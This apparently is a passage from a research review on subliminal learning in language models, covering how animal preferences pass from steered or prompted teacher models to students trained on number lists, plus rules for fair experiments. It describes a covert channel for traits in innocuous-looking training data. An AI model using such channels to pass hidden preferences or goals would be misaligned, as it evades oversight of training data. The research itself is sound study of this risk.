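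### Failures that other settings reversed

Several traits that earlier experiments failed to transfer have since passed between models. In Blank and colleagues' experiments, neither training nor steering vectors produced a preference for frogs or rabbits. Both preferences passed strongly in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, with rank 1 and a higher learning rate than preferences for cats or owls needed. So did a preference for kangaroos, which Cloud and colleagues had been unable to transfer. A preference for leopards still didn't pass reliably.

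The frog and rabbit results come from one training run each, and they are based on how often the student mentions the animal in everyday answers, not in one-word replies. Still, they weaken the claim that a trait passes only if its steering vector can produce it. Either the original vectors were poorly chosen, or students can learn something from the numbers beyond what those vectors capture.

Some transfer between model families also appeared with more data. The same researchers trained a Llama student on a million number lists generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student named cats in a few percent of answers, up from none of 1,000 before training. Qwen students trained on the same data with the same settings named cats in 57% to 80% of answers. Blank and colleagues had used a hundredth as many lists when they found no transfer between Qwen and OLMo.

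The Llama experiment had no control student, so training on numbers could itself have made cat answers more common. If the result is real, the weak transfer seen between small Pythia and OLMo models also occurs between larger, instruction-tuned models. Whether or not it is real, transfer is much stronger between matching models.

Morgulis and Hewitt also reversed a failure to transfer, in their case by changing the teachers. With prompted teachers, they found meaningful transfer of animal preferences in only one of four models, Qwen. All four, including Llama and Phi, a small Microsoft model, acquired the preferences from steered teachers. The three that had failed earlier could evidently learn from number lists, so the prompted teachers' signal was probably too weak. Settings also matter less when the signal is strong. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* found that transfer from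 steered teachers was about the same at every rank from 1 to 256.

### Rules for a fair comparison

These results suggest some rules for testing whether a trait survives rewording or reaches a different student.

1. Tune each condition separately, and give the controls the same search. The best of many runs will look good by luck alone. If twenty runs differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 3 points, the best will on average be about 5.6 points above the mean. Tang and colleagues reduced this problem by choosing the learning rate with one set of questions and measuring transfer with another.

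2. Generate several datasets from each teacher, and keep the number of different examples equal. Because the seed behind the lists matters more than the training seed, three students of one dataset are a poor substitute for students of three datasets.

3. Test each student in the context it trained in, and test its control in the same context. Use more than one kind of question. Many Qwen students answer "Qwen" when asked to name their favourite animal in one word, but mention the animal when they write a story.

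4. Report how well each student still handles ordinary text. The Pythia students that acquired a preference under the best settings in the optimizer comparison had a prediction loss roughly 1 to 4 nats higher than before. That means they gave the correct next token between about 3 and 55 times less probability on average, and their controls deteriorated less. Transfer at that price shows that a signal exists, but not that it would matter in normal use.

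5. Include a positive control. Before blaming a mismatch in weights, show that the student can acquire the same trait from a teacher made from its own base model, with the same kind of data. The control's signal should be about as strong as the one under test. A Llama student that learns from a steered Llama teacher can learn from numbers, but it might still miss the much fainter signal of a prompted Qwen.

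Even with these precautions, the best settings for detecting a signal may not be the ones a developer would choose. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* chose the learning rate that gave the best predictions of new number lists, and found that the cat and dolphin preferences still passed at low ranks but the owl and dog preferences hardly passed at any rank. To estimate the practical risk, researchers need to test the settings that developers actually use, even though studying the channel requires the settings that reveal the most transfer.
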